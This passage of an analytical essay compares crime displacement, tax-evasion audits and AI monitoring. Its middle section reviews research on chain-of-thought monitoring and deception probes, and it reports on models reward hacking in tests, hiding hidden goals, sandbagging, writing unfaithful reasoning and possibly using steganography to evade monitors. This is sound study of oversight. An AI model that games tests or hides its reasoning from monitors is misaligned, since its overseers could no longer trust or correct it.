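Errors in recorded crime can also make monitoring look less effective than it is. Abt and colleagues mention recent work suggesting that problem-oriented policing leads residents to call the police more often, which would hide part of the reduction in crime. In Bogotá, Blattman and colleagues checked for such errors by surveying roughly 24,000 residents about crimes they had not reported, and found no sign that the patrols had changed how much crime went unreported. Such a survey can help measure theft and assault,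 but would reveal little about offenses with no obvious victim.

Even the Jersey City study had this gap. Its observers could only count prostitution they saw on the street, and Weisburd and colleagues say that it was "not uncommon" for offenders at the two sites to change how they worked. Some prostitutes began arranging to meet clients privately. The count missed these meetings, so the fall of almost 70% applies only to visible street prostitution, and nobody knows how much continued out of sight.

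Little research examines whether offenders change their methods. Only 49 of the observations in Guerette and Bowers concerned method, and their breakdown has no row for displacement to new offenders. Better evidence comes from payment-card fraud and the trial in Chile's fish markets, but neither is part of the policing literature that the criminologists' claim is based on.

CREST, a British research center on security threats, found the same imbalance when it reviewed studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 studies that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55%) found some, including 28 that found offenses moving to another place. Only a few found a change of target, method or type of offense, and one found a change of offender. The 55% is about twice the 26% in Guerette and Bowers, probably in part because CREST counts a study as positive if it found any kind of displacement.

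CREST also reports that 30 of the 33 studies that measured diffusion found it, and concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers seem to look for displacement routinely but write about diffusion mainly when they have seen it. In the review by Bowers and colleagues, 43% of studies reported diffusion, 5% reported its absence and most of the rest didn't examine it.

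CREST's review found a change of offenders in only one case, the port of Rotterdam. After the port introduced a range of security measures, employees of port companies and government agencies became involved in cocaine trafficking, and organized criminals used the access and information that came with their jobs. CREST doesn't report how much cocaine moved this way or whether total trafficking fell, so the case can't show that the security measures failed. But guards who catch fewer intruders may wrongly conclude that smuggling has declined when the smugglers now rely on people who are allowed to be there.

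### The criminologists' reply

Criminologists argue that the reasons that keep offenders from moving to a new street also keep them from adopting new methods, which take effort and skill too. Weisburd and colleagues accept that some offenders in Jersey City adapted, but think total crime probably still fell because others gave up and the adaptations could not make up for all the crime prevented. This is plausible, but they inferred the fall in total crime and did not measure it.

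They also argue that a changed method can do less harm. Prostitution that moves indoors causes less disorder on the street, which the police and the neighbors may count as a success. CREST recommends comparing the harm that an intervention prevents with the harm that it displaces, and notes that few studies do. But a changed method can also do more harm. Rotterdam may now have fewer intruders but more corrupt employees, which a port could reasonably regard as worse.

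The reply is a convincing answer to the claim that crime always moves and monitoring is pointless. Hidden displacement would have to be very large to cancel reductions of 10% to 30%, and that much would be hard to hide for burglary and other crimes that victims report. The reply is much weaker as evidence that the remaining offenders resemble the ones who get caught. If opportunists stop and committed offenders adapt, as predicted in the police guide, successful prevention will make the record less representative.

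The made-up monitor from earlier catches 90% of naive acts and 10% of sophisticated ones, in a year with 900 naive acts and 100 sophisticated ones. If better-publicized monitoring stops 300 of the naive acts, and offenders replace 30 of those with sophisticated ones, total misbehavior falls from 1,000 acts to 730. The monitoring has then prevented 270 acts and displaced 30. The number of acts that the monitor misses barely changes, from 180 to 177, but the sophisticated share of those misses rises from half to about two thirds.

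## The view that capable deception still leaves readable traces

According to both views so far, skilled wrongdoers are harder to catch than clumsy ones. Many AI safety researchers think AI models may be an exception. People can plan a fraud in their heads, but AI models do much of their planning in writing, where a monitor can read it.

The argument has four steps:

1. Serious deception is hard. A model that sabotages a project in secret has to plan ahead, anticipate checks and keep its story straight.
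2. Models can't do hard tasks without long written reasoning.
3. Reasoning that plans a deception mentions the deception.
4. A monitor can read that reasoning and recognize what it describes.

If all four steps hold, the detection rate rises with the difficulty of the misbehavior, the opposite of what the concealment view predicts. In the made-up year with 900 naive acts and 100 sophisticated ones, a monitor that detects 70% of the naive acts and 95% of the sophisticated ones would catch 630 and 95. Sophisticated acts would then make up 13% of detected acts but 10% of all misbehavior, so wrongdoers would look slightly more skilled in the record than they are.

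Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made the best-known version of this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Their claims are more limited than the four steps. They argue that current models must write down some of their reasoning when a task is hard enough, and that people can usually understand it. The written reasoning could still omit the incriminating part, and they leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. In the paper's subtitle, they call the opportunity to monitor this reasoning "fragile".

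They also distinguish necessity from propensity. A model may write down a plan because it can't carry out the plan otherwise (necessity), or out of habit, without needing to (propensity). Models that cheated in tests have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning, but nobody knows how much of this was only habit. A habit could disappear in the next model, so the argument depends mainly on necessity.

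### Why long reasoning has to be written down

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which produce one token (a word or part of a word) per pass through a stack of layers. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To build further on a result from a late layer, the model has to write it down and read it on the next pass. The chain of thought therefore serves as the model's working memory.

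In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can read. To calculate it, they break the computation into simple operations with at most two inputs and count the longest sequence in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one.

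For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, they found a depth of at most

**4,370 + 8 × log₂ T**

where T is the length of the text in tokens. That comes to 4,490 at the longest text the model accepts, and doubling the length adds only 8 steps. The limit for the largest Gemma 3 model is 11,662. Writing removes the limit, because each new token allows another pass. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the small model could do up to about 4.5 million steps in a row.

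The calculation shows that some computations must go through the text, but not which ones. Nobody knows how many steps it takes to plan a convincing lie, and 4,490 might be enough for a simple one.

### Experiments with hints

Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested the necessity argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They gave Google's Gemini models difficult science questions with hints. Some hints stated an answer, while others required a calculation to decode. As Dhoot and Hao (2026) explain in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, the models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. With complex hints, the models chose the hinted answer about as rarely as they did with no hint, and when they did follow one, they did the calculation in their visible reasoning.

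Dhoot and Hao repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. For each model, they used 60 questions that it could answer correctly in at least two of four attempts, so a switch to the hinted wrong answer probably came from the hint. Simple hints raised the rate of silent switching by between 3 percentage points (for gpt-oss-120b, among others) and 38 points (for GPT-5.5). Complex hints raised it by at most 5 points. This fits the necessity argument, but the experiment can't show whether the models were unable to decode the complex hints silently or were just less inclined to follow them.

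METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports a more direct test. METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B math problems they couldn't solve, plus a clue to the answer, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and checked which ones each model could understand without writing anything.

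METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. The model plausibly failed both to show its steps and to mention the clue in only three of them, and METR thinks those three might be labeling errors. The standard was lenient, because a model passed if it wrote out the calculation, even if it lied about where the numbers came from. Models often failed when METR required them to acknowledge the clue, even when the clue was complex.

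A visible calculation may be enough for monitoring. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the other model's reasoning and answer, but not the clue, and asked whether that model had used a clue. o3 identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest ones. That false-alarm rate would be a problem if cheating were rare. If ten of 10,000 runs were cheats, o3 would probably flag all ten, along with about 380 honest runs.

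The detector also caught about 99% of cases with the easiest clues. Detection therefore rose with the difficulty of the clues, as the argument predicts, but had little room to rise. Cheating may have been unusually easy to spot here because a model that solves a very hard problem without a plausible derivation looks suspicious whatever else it writes.

METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, and worried that the prompt also made them mention the clues more often. It then recruited people to write prompts that would make the models obscure their reasoning. The results held up under this modest pressure, but that is weaker evidence than a test on a model with its own reasons to hide something would provide.

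### How well models control what they write

A model that has to write down its plan could still try to disguise it. Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) measured a simpler skill in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*. They gave models ordinary problems and told them how to write their reasoning, such as in only lowercase letters or without a certain word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 5% of the time when asked to do things like reason about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome".

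OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. The models followed instructions to control their chains of thought between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly.

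Larger models had more control over their reasoning, but control fell when problems were harder or the models reasoned for longer. This supports the argument, since a model would then be worst at disguising its reasoning on the tasks that require the most of it. But a model that is bad at avoiding a word might still be good at disguising a plan, for instance by finding an innocent-sounding reason for each harmful step.

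These results also go out of date quickly. Developers have since tested newer models. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI found substantially more control in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessors, although OpenAI thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

### Five conditions

Davies and Bearman add two conditions about the monitoring to the earlier three, which concern the reasoning itself. They don't claim the five are a complete list, but every failure they found in the research literature violates at least one.

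| Condition | How it can fail | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning exists, and the model needs it for complex work | The model reasons in its activations instead | Outside experts' access to raw reasoning and details of the model's design |
| People can read it | It drifts into private shorthand | Legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the model's real computation | The model justifies an answer it had already chosen | Several tests of faithfulness |
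| The monitor catches harmful behavior | The monitor is too weak | Share of harmful behavior missed |
| It reveals more than actions do | A monitor does just as well without it | Detection with and without the reasoning |

Some serious harms may require little reasoning. An agent with access to an important system might need only one command to damage it, and Korbak and colleagues expect such cases to become more common as people give AI systems higher-stakes work.

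The necessity argument depends on how hard the misbehavior is, not how hard the surrounding task is. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports an early result that seems to contradict the argument: models were on average less open about using a hint when the question was harder. But a hard question can come with an easy hint. METR tried three of Anthropic's hints and found that every model it tested could understand them without writing anything. The worst case for a monitor may be a difficult task with an easy way to cheat.

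As models improve, they can also do harder tasks without written reasoning. Dhoot and Hao compared how often models could decode a hint with written reasoning and without it. Most models needed to write to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. A safety argument that depends on models needing to write out their reasoning therefore needs to be rechecked for each model and kind of task. More reassuringly, when models followed hints they could have decoded silently, they usually mentioned them anyway. The share that went unmentioned never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and task. Dhoot and Hao attribute this to the models' propensity to write out their reasoning, and warn that it could disappear if developers trained models against monitors.

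A change in design could remove the need for writing more abruptly. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the depth of a standard transformer as roughly

**L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)**

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of each layer, S is the length of the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. A made-up model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Doubling its width adds only 240.

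If the same model could feed its activations straight back into its first layer 100 times before writing anything, its depth would be 516,000. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Researchers have built models that reason in activations like this, though no company has confirmed using a fully latent design in a leading model. Looped transformers, one of several intermediate designs, run the same layers several times in each pass and can be as shallow as ordinary models or much deeper, depending on the number of loops.

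By design, the depth measure does not account for whether people can understand what a model writes, so reasoning that has turned into gibberish still counts as text. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI added plain-language translations when it published the reasoning of some misbehaving agents, presumably because readers couldn't follow the original. This loss of readability is at least visible, and developers can track it easily. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having an ordinary language model rate how legible the reasoning is.

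**Faithfulness.** Readable reasoning can also be misleading. Davies and Bearman describe three ways this happens, each of which needs its own test:

- A model may choose an answer first and invent the justification afterward. Researchers check for this by planting a hint and seeing whether the model admits that it mattered.
- A model may need the extra passes that writing gives it, while the words themselves have little to do with what it computes. Researchers can alter the text and see whether the answer changes.
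- A model may encode information in its choice of words (steganography). If someone rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning and the model then does worse, the exact wording was doing hidden work.

Models invent justifications often enough that researchers can find examples without planting anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and found that they sometimes argued for "yes" to both. Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered 16.3% of pairs unfaithfully, and DeepSeek R1 5.3%.

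This kind of unfaithfulness threatens the argument less than it appears to. A model can invent a justification afterward only if it could reach the answer without the reasoning, and the necessity argument never covered such easy cases. Omissions aren't always dishonest either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that many studies treat an unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithful reasoning, even though a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step explanation. Steganography would be far more damaging to the argument, because it would let a model do long reasoning in text that looked harmless.

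A monitor can fail even when the reasoning is readable and true. Davies and Bearman note that a biased argument in the chain of thought can persuade the monitor without any attempt to deceive it. They also want developers to report how much access to the reasoning helps a monitor compared with seeing actions alone. OpenAI's tests, which build on *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan and colleagues (2025), compare monitors that see only actions, only reasoning, or both. If the advantage of reading the reasoning shrinks, either the reasoning has become less informative or, more encouragingly, monitors have become better at judging actions.

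### Detectors that need no confession

Probes offer a second way to detect deception because they read a model's activations rather than its text. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize statements that a model believes to be false. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, half of which contain such a statement. To get reliable labels, they chose cases where the conversation shows what is true, as when a model contradicts a result it has just received. They built most of the data by taking an existing conversation and adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and an honest or dishonest reply.

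The researchers then tested the probes on AI agents that were given an ordinary job and, in some runs, a hidden task as well. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's reading when the model's reply was "No" with its reading when the reply was "Yes".

The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful step a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 50%. On two sets of tests, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes scored 98.7% and 98.0%. The best language models that read the agents' actions scored 97.7% and 97.6%.

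The gap was much wider when false alarms had to be rare. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than did Kimi K3, a large language model reading the actions. But even a 1% rate adds up over a long task. If false alarms were independent, an honest agent that took 100 steps would have a 63% chance of setting off at least one.

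The comparison also gave the probes an advantage, because the language models couldn't see the agents' reasoning or system prompts, while an agent's activations reflect everything it has read, including its instructions. The researchers counted the steps before the hidden task began as harmless, so the probes weren't merely detecting those instructions. But the results don't show that probes beat monitors that read chains of thought. The agents were also told to misbehave, and their activations may differ from those of a model that misbehaves without being told to.

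A harder test used eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Because the same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another, a monitor that reads only the denial can't distinguish the two. The probes scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the models, 81% and 83% on two, and 63% on the last, which was meant to underperform on math. On average, measuring how strongly each model leaned toward "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had been truthful worked about as well as the probes.

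The score rose from 63% to 93% once the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model did not believe it had the goal until then, in which case its denial wasn't a lie in the sense the probe had learned.

Another of the eight models was trained to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with users of the free service. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, which is no better than chance. An auditor posing as a free user would have found nothing, even though the model did nothing to evade the probe.

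## Are those who get caught less capable than those who do not?

If skilled wrongdoers are harder to catch, the people who get caught should be less capable, on average, than the people who get away with it. To check this, researchers need information about the offenders the monitor missed. Criminologists have mostly asked young people to report their own offenses. Tax researchers have compared ordinary audits with more specialized ones and with taxpayers' own later disclosures. Researchers in the two fields have reached different answers.

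### Clever delinquents and the police

Young people who break the law have lower IQ scores, on average, than those who don't. The differential detection hypothesis explains this as a selection effect. It holds that clever delinquents offend as much as others but avoid getting caught by the police, so samples drawn from police records include too few of them.

Some figures in the reference entry *Intelligence and Crime* fit the hypothesis that offenders who get caught are less capable. Among 4,552 Danish men, those with at least two recorded offenses by age 20 scored a standard deviation (about 15 IQ points) below nonoffenders. Among 430 boys in Pittsburgh, those who admitted serious offenses scored only 8 to 10 points lower. The gap may be wider in police records because the police catch less intelligent offenders more often. But the two samples also differ in age, country and type of offense.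 Detection by the police also can't explain all of the gap, because it appears even when boys report their own offenses.

Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, tested whether less intelligent delinquents are more likely to be caught, using 13-year-olds from a single birth cohort in Dunedin, New Zealand. They compared delinquents known to the police with others who admitted a similar number of equally serious offenses but had no police record. The average IQs of the two groups did not differ significantly, and both were significantly below the average for nondelinquents. If intelligence had helped these children avoid the police, the undetected group should have scored higher.

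The comparison was well designed, but it can't rule out a small difference. Offenses at 13 rarely take much planning, so being clever would rarely help. The study also counted undetected delinquents only if they confessed to the researchers. A child who hid offenses from both the police and the researchers would have been counted as a nondelinquent, and a clever one would have raised that group's average.

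*The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) used data from Add Health, a large American survey that follows people from adolescence into adulthood. It defined criminal success as committing crimes without being detected or arrested, and found that people with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to achieve it.

That could be because intelligent people commit different crimes, not because they hide them better. *Examining the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Arrest* (Altikriti, 2023) analyzed 3,605 people from Add Health and 1,354 from Pathways, a study of serious young offenders. People with higher IQs had fewer arrests overall. They committed fewer aggressive offenses, which lowered their arrests, but more property offenses, which raised them.

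A made-up example shows how much the type of crime can matter. Suppose the police solve half of all assaults and a tenth of all thefts, whoever commits them. If low scorers commit 60 assaults and 40 thefts, they are arrested 34 times. If high scorers commit 20 assaults and 80 thefts, they are arrested 18 times. The high scorers have about half as many arrests per offense, though they are no better at avoiding arrest for either crime.

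Comparing people who have been arrested with people who haven't can also hide a real difference in skill. Minkler, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *The Dark Figure of Delinquency*, asked 253 young people in residential placements about their offenses. The young people reported more than 25 offenses for every contact with the police, and some reported over 290. One contact per 25 offenses is a 4% risk per offense. If that risk is independent for each offense, someone who commits 50 offenses has an 87% chance of getting caught at least once. Someone skilled enough to halve the risk still has a 64% chance. Both will probably be in the "known to police" group, so the comparison is a poor way to detect differences in skill among frequent offenders.

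Where offenders live matters too. *Differential item functioning in reports of delinquent behavior* covers 7,730 American children aged 10 and 11. Black children were more likely than White children with the same underlying level of delinquency to say that the police had arrested them or picked them up. The difference shrank and was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for neighborhood safety. If children in heavily policed areas also have lower test scores, perhaps because their schools are worse, a researcher could mistake the effects of heavier policing for less skillful offending. Yun and Lee (2013) designed *IQ and Delinquency* to address this problem by examining whether the relationship between verbal IQ and arrest among persistent delinquents in Add Health depends on neighborhood disadvantage.

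The evidence on youth crime is therefore mixed, and any effect of intelligence on who gets caught is probably modest. All of these tests rely on offenders to report their own offenses, which is a serious weakness because the people best at keeping secrets are the most likely to be missing from the data.

### What random audits found

Tax offices can do better because they can audit people at random. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, usually audits returns that look suspicious, but its National Research Program selects returns randomly. Nobody can avoid selection by looking innocent, so any remaining bias must come from what auditors find during the audit.

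Guyton and colleagues analyzed 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013, including 12,003 of people in the top 1% by reported income. Auditors found that taxpayers had not reported 4.0% of their true income. The rate was between 4% and 5% for most income groups, but it fell sharply within the top 0.1%, to 0.6% in the top 0.01%, so the richest taxpayers appeared to be the most honest.

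The audits found that evasion falls toward the top of the income distribution, which would be surprising if true, given where top earners get their money. In the bottom 99%, about 90% of income is wages and pensions, which employers and pension funds report to the IRS. The IRS estimates that people fail to report only 1% of such income. The top 0.01% get about two thirds of their income from private businesses, capital gains and similar sources, on which the IRS receives much less information. When income has only some outside reporting, the IRS estimates that people fail to report 17% of it. Evasion should therefore rise toward the top.

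### Businesses that auditors didn't open

Part of the explanation is what auditors examined. Sole proprietors report their business income on their personal tax returns, which the auditors checked thoroughly, and 37% of that income was missing. Richer people more often own partnerships or S corporations, called pass-through businesses, which pay no corporate income tax and whose income is reported on the owners' personal returns. Auditors found only 5% of this income missing.

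But auditors who checked an owner's return went on to examine the business in less than 5% of cases, according to Equitable Growth's *Tax evasion at the top of the U.S. income distribution*, a summary by three of the researchers. When the IRS audited 4,515 S corporation returns at random for 2003 and 2004, it found that 19.5% of net business income had gone unreported. The highest earners get about 45% of their income through pass-through businesses, compared with less than 5% for the bottom 90%, so this gap in the audits mostly conceals evasion at the top.

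Even the S corporation audits probably missed some evasion. For large S corporations, they found about 15% of income unreported at most levels of owner income, but only about 5% when the owner was in the top 0.1%. The IRS later required people to disclose a type of insurance arrangement that it suspected was a tax dodge. 12,874 S corporation owners disclosed one, and an internal IRS review judged most of the arrangements abusive. Very rich owners of large S corporations were especially likely to have one, although the audits had made this group look unusually compliant.

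Guyton and colleagues call all of this pass-through evasion sophisticated, which overstates the evaders' skill. An auditor who never opens a company's books will miss even crude fraud in them. The problem is mainly a gap in coverage, as it was in the cybersecurity tests where OpenAI wasn't running its monitors. Some owners may choose these businesses because auditors rarely look inside, but we can't tell from the audit data how many do.

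### Foreign accounts

Secret foreign accounts are a clearer case of concealment. In 2008 the United States began a crackdown that led tens of thousands of taxpayers to disclose accounts they had hidden from the IRS. Some of them had already been randomly audited, so Guyton and colleagues could check whether the auditors had noticed the accounts. To protect confidentiality, they report small counts only as "fewer than 5", which is enough to calculate an upper bound on the detection rate.

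| People who later disclosed foreign accounts | Audited at random beforehand | Flagged by auditors | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time reporters with accounts in tax havens, audited once auditors had begun checking for foreign accounts | 41 | Fewer than 5 | 10% |
| All first-time reporters | 187 | Fewer than 5 | 2% |
| Members of the voluntary disclosure program whose account reporting auditors had checked | 98 | Fewer than 5 | 4% |

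These samples are small, and some people on the lists may have had honest reasons for their accounts. The method also makes auditors look worse than they were, because anyone they caught had no secret left to disclose and so was not on the lists. Guyton and colleagues therefore also counted the foreign-account violations that auditors found in the whole random sample. In each income group, auditors found violations in a much smaller share of taxpayers than later came forward.

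The people who came forward were disproportionately rich. According to Equitable Growth, nearly 7% of the top 0.01% were on the lists, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 people in the bottom 99%. The lists could be misleading because they contain only people who chose to disclose. Leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank suggest the true concentration may be even greater. The wealthiest 0.01% of Scandinavians owned 52% of the Scandinavian money there, while the top 0.01% of American earners owned 21% of the money that first-time reporters disclosed in tax havens.

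### When part of the evasion exceeds the total

Guyton and colleagues also compared the random audits with the IRS's ordinary audits, which target people it suspects. In an average year between 2007 and 2013, the IRS put 17% of the top 0.01% through ordinary audits, and its auditors recommended $967 million in extra tax. Even if everyone else in the group paid in full, the group evaded 1.2% of the tax it owed. The estimate from the random audits was less than 0.05%.

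Evasion by some members of a group can't exceed evasion by all of them, so the random audits must have missed something or drawn an unusually honest sample. Guyton and colleagues concede that the difference may not be statistically significant, but they point out that the comparison assumes targeted auditors found every dollar the group evaded, which is very unlikely. If the auditors found half, the random audits should have implied twice the targeted total, and the data rule that out with high confidence.

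These figures are the auditors' initial recommendations, so some of the $967 million may not have been owed. The top 0.01% dispute more than half of the extra tax that auditors recommend, compared with 10% to 20% for the bottom 90%. The law is often unclear for those at the top, and the study counts honest mistakes as evasion, so not all of the missing income reflects an attempt to cheat.

### How much the audits missed

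To estimate the total, Guyton and colleagues added foreign-account and pass-through evasion to what the random auditors had found, under three sets of assumptions.

| | Random audits alone | Low estimate | Main estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1%'s true income that went unreported | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Top 1%'s share of all unreported income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |

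The range is wide because nobody has audited a random sample of rich people thoroughly enough to replace the assumptions. For example, the low estimate assumes that Americans held $750 billion in tax havens in 2007, the main estimate assumes $1.058 trillion, and the high estimate assumes $1.5 trillion. Bank reports from 2015 to 2018 show about $2 trillion, which fits the main estimate if the accounts grew by about 8% a year.

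All three estimates raise total unreported income by only 11% to 29%. The random audits gave a reasonable idea of how much income went unreported but a poor idea of who was responsible. In the main estimate, about $130 billion of the added income comes from pass-through businesses and $60 billion from foreign accounts, so most of the correction comes from records that auditors seldom examined.

Guyton and colleagues attribute the missed evasion to the audit procedures of the time, not to the random selection. Random selection only removes bias in who gets audited. Auditors who lack the time, training or information to find a certain kind of evasion will miss it in a random sample too. Specialists auditing the same sample might have found much more.

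### The dispute over who holds the missing income

The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter think these estimates assign too much evasion to the rich. Their 2021 comment on an early version of the study objected to how it estimated the amount of evasion that random audits miss among the rich. The comment did not dispute that the audits miss a lot, according to Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021), in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter*.

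One disagreement is about differences between auditors. The most thorough auditors find about three times as much unreported income as average ones. Official estimates correct for this by scaling up detected evasion to the level expected if the most thorough auditors had examined everyone.

Reck and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example in which 10% of auditors find all the evasion and 90% find a fifth of it. Together they find 28% of all evasion, so multiplying what they found by about 3.6 gives the right total. But the right multiplier for an individual is 1 after a thorough audit and 5 after a typical one. Auten and Splinter argue that people with a lot of detected evasion probably had thorough auditors, so a uniform multiplier exaggerates their evasion and pushes them too far up the income ranking. Reck and colleagues reply that a uniform multiplier also understates evasion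 by people who had typical auditors and ranks them too low, so the net error could be in either direction.

Guyton and colleagues then tried Auten and Splinter's alternative, which uses multipliers that fall from 8 for people with very little detected evasion to 1 for people with the most. This lowered estimated evasion in the top 1%, and they conceded that the uniform method might overstate evasion at the very top. The 2021 version of their study estimated that the top 1% fail to report more than 20% of their income. The December 2025 version uses a different method to allocate what ordinary auditors miss, and its main estimate is 17.1%. The critics seem to have had a point, although the revised figure is still far above the 2.3% found in random audits.

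The other disagreement is about how much of all unreported income belongs to the top 1%. The answer depends heavily on how researchers rank people, because hiding income makes a person look poorer. In the random audits, the tenth of taxpayers with the lowest reported incomes accounted for 21% of the evasion detected. When Guyton and colleagues ranked people by corrected income instead, the bottom tenth accounted for 1.4%. People whose hidden income the auditors miss are still ranked too low, so a rich person who hides income well enough can appear in the data as an honest poor person.

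Splinter defended the Auten-Splinter method in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023). The method assigns 16% of unreported income to the top 1% by true income, and Splinter says it matches the audit data whether one ranks people by reported or true income. Guyton and colleagues put the share between 21.9% and 39.4% once they include the evasion that only thorough auditors find.

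Splinter also criticized the economists Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman for allocating unreported business income largely in proportion to reported business income. If a taxpayer becomes more honest and reports more, the economists' method assigns that person more evasion, which Splinter calls "backwards". This criticism is fair when the method is applied to individuals.

Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) reply in *Income Inequality in the United States* that the audits Auten and Splinter rely on leave most partnership and S corporation income unexamined. This is a strong answer to the claim that matching the audit data makes an estimate accurate, because an estimate built to match what auditors caught will also miss what they overlooked. It doesn't prove that the alternative is right, however, since nobody knows whether unreported profits follow reported ones. Guyton and colleagues'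 study doesn't provide independent support either, because Zucman co-wrote both.

Both sides have cited an older audit study by the economist Joel Slemrod. The Australian Financial Review's *What if the 1pc aren't getting that much richer?* (2024) reports that Slemrod told a journalist the study was out of date and recommended the 2021 version of Guyton and colleagues' work. Slemrod isn't neutral either, because he has written about hidden foreign accounts with several of the Guyton study's authors.

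This dispute is part of a larger one about inequality. Brookings' *Measuring income inequality* reports two teams' estimates of the top 1%'s share of income after taxes and transfers in 2019, which were 15% and 9%. In Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter responds to Saez and Zucman* (2020), Splinter called the treatment of unreported income the most important difference between the teams. Piketty and colleagues now attribute to tax evasion only 5% of the teams' disagreement about how much the top 1%'s pretax share has risen since 1979. They say earlier comparisons mixed evasion with legally tax-exempt business income. Evasion may therefore matter little for the trend in inequality, even if auditors have a badly distorted picture of who evades.

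### Why ability matters more in tax

Criminologists use intelligence as their measure of ability, whereas tax researchers use income. Nobody has shown that undetected tax evaders are cleverer than detected ones, only that they are richer. Unlike a 13-year-old shoplifter, who has to rely on their own ability, a rich person can hire someone who understands tax law, for a fee that is trivial compared with the tax at stake.

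Tax evasion also has no victim to report it, so skill can matter more in avoiding detection. An auditor has to find a hidden bank account unaided, often from records that the evader supplied. This would fit Altikriti's results, since the victim of an aggressive offense is usually a witness to it.

If this explanation is right, ability should matter little even in tax when someone else reports the income. The audits show this for wages, only 0.2% of which they found unreported. In 2014 the United States applied this principle to foreign accounts by requiring foreign banks to report their American customers. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a log that the agent doesn't write and can't edit.

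## Do offenders change their methods once they are watched?

Comparing caught offenders with uncaught ones doesn't show whether monitoring made anyone more evasive. A rich taxpayer with a secret Swiss account might have kept it secret at any audit rate. To see whether monitoring changes people's methods, researchers have to compare offenders who face a monitor with similar ones who don't, and count offenses without relying on the monitor. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak did both in their trial of Chile's September ban on selling hake. Payment-card fraud offers weaker evidence because no country assigned secure cards at random, but the record covers about 20 years.

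### The trial in Chile's fish markets

The trial took place in 2015 and covered 106 circuits in Chile's five central regions, outside the capital. A circuit is a group of vendors who move together between outdoor markets on fixed days of the week. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak randomly assigned 83 circuits to inspections and 23 to none. Inspectors from the national fisheries agency searched stalls and issued fines as usual, without knowing they were part of a study. In some areas, including some without inspections, the agency also sent letters, flyers and posters asking people to respect the ban.

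To count illegal sales, the researchers used 29 mystery shoppers, mostly women between 40 and 50, who looked like typical customers. Vendors didn't know most of their customers, so a stranger asking for hake wasn't suspicious. The shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls and asked for hake even when they couldn't see any. Some vendors sold it from out of sight. Others passed off fresh hake as frozen stock from before the ban, which was also illegal to sell, but inspectors were more lenient about it.

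The table shows the change in the share of stalls selling hake, in percentage points, relative to circuits with neither inspections nor the information campaign.

| | Visible fresh hake | Hake in any form |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections only | −17.8 | −13.0 |
| Information campaign only | −13.3 | −13.1 |
| Both | −17.9 | −13.9 |

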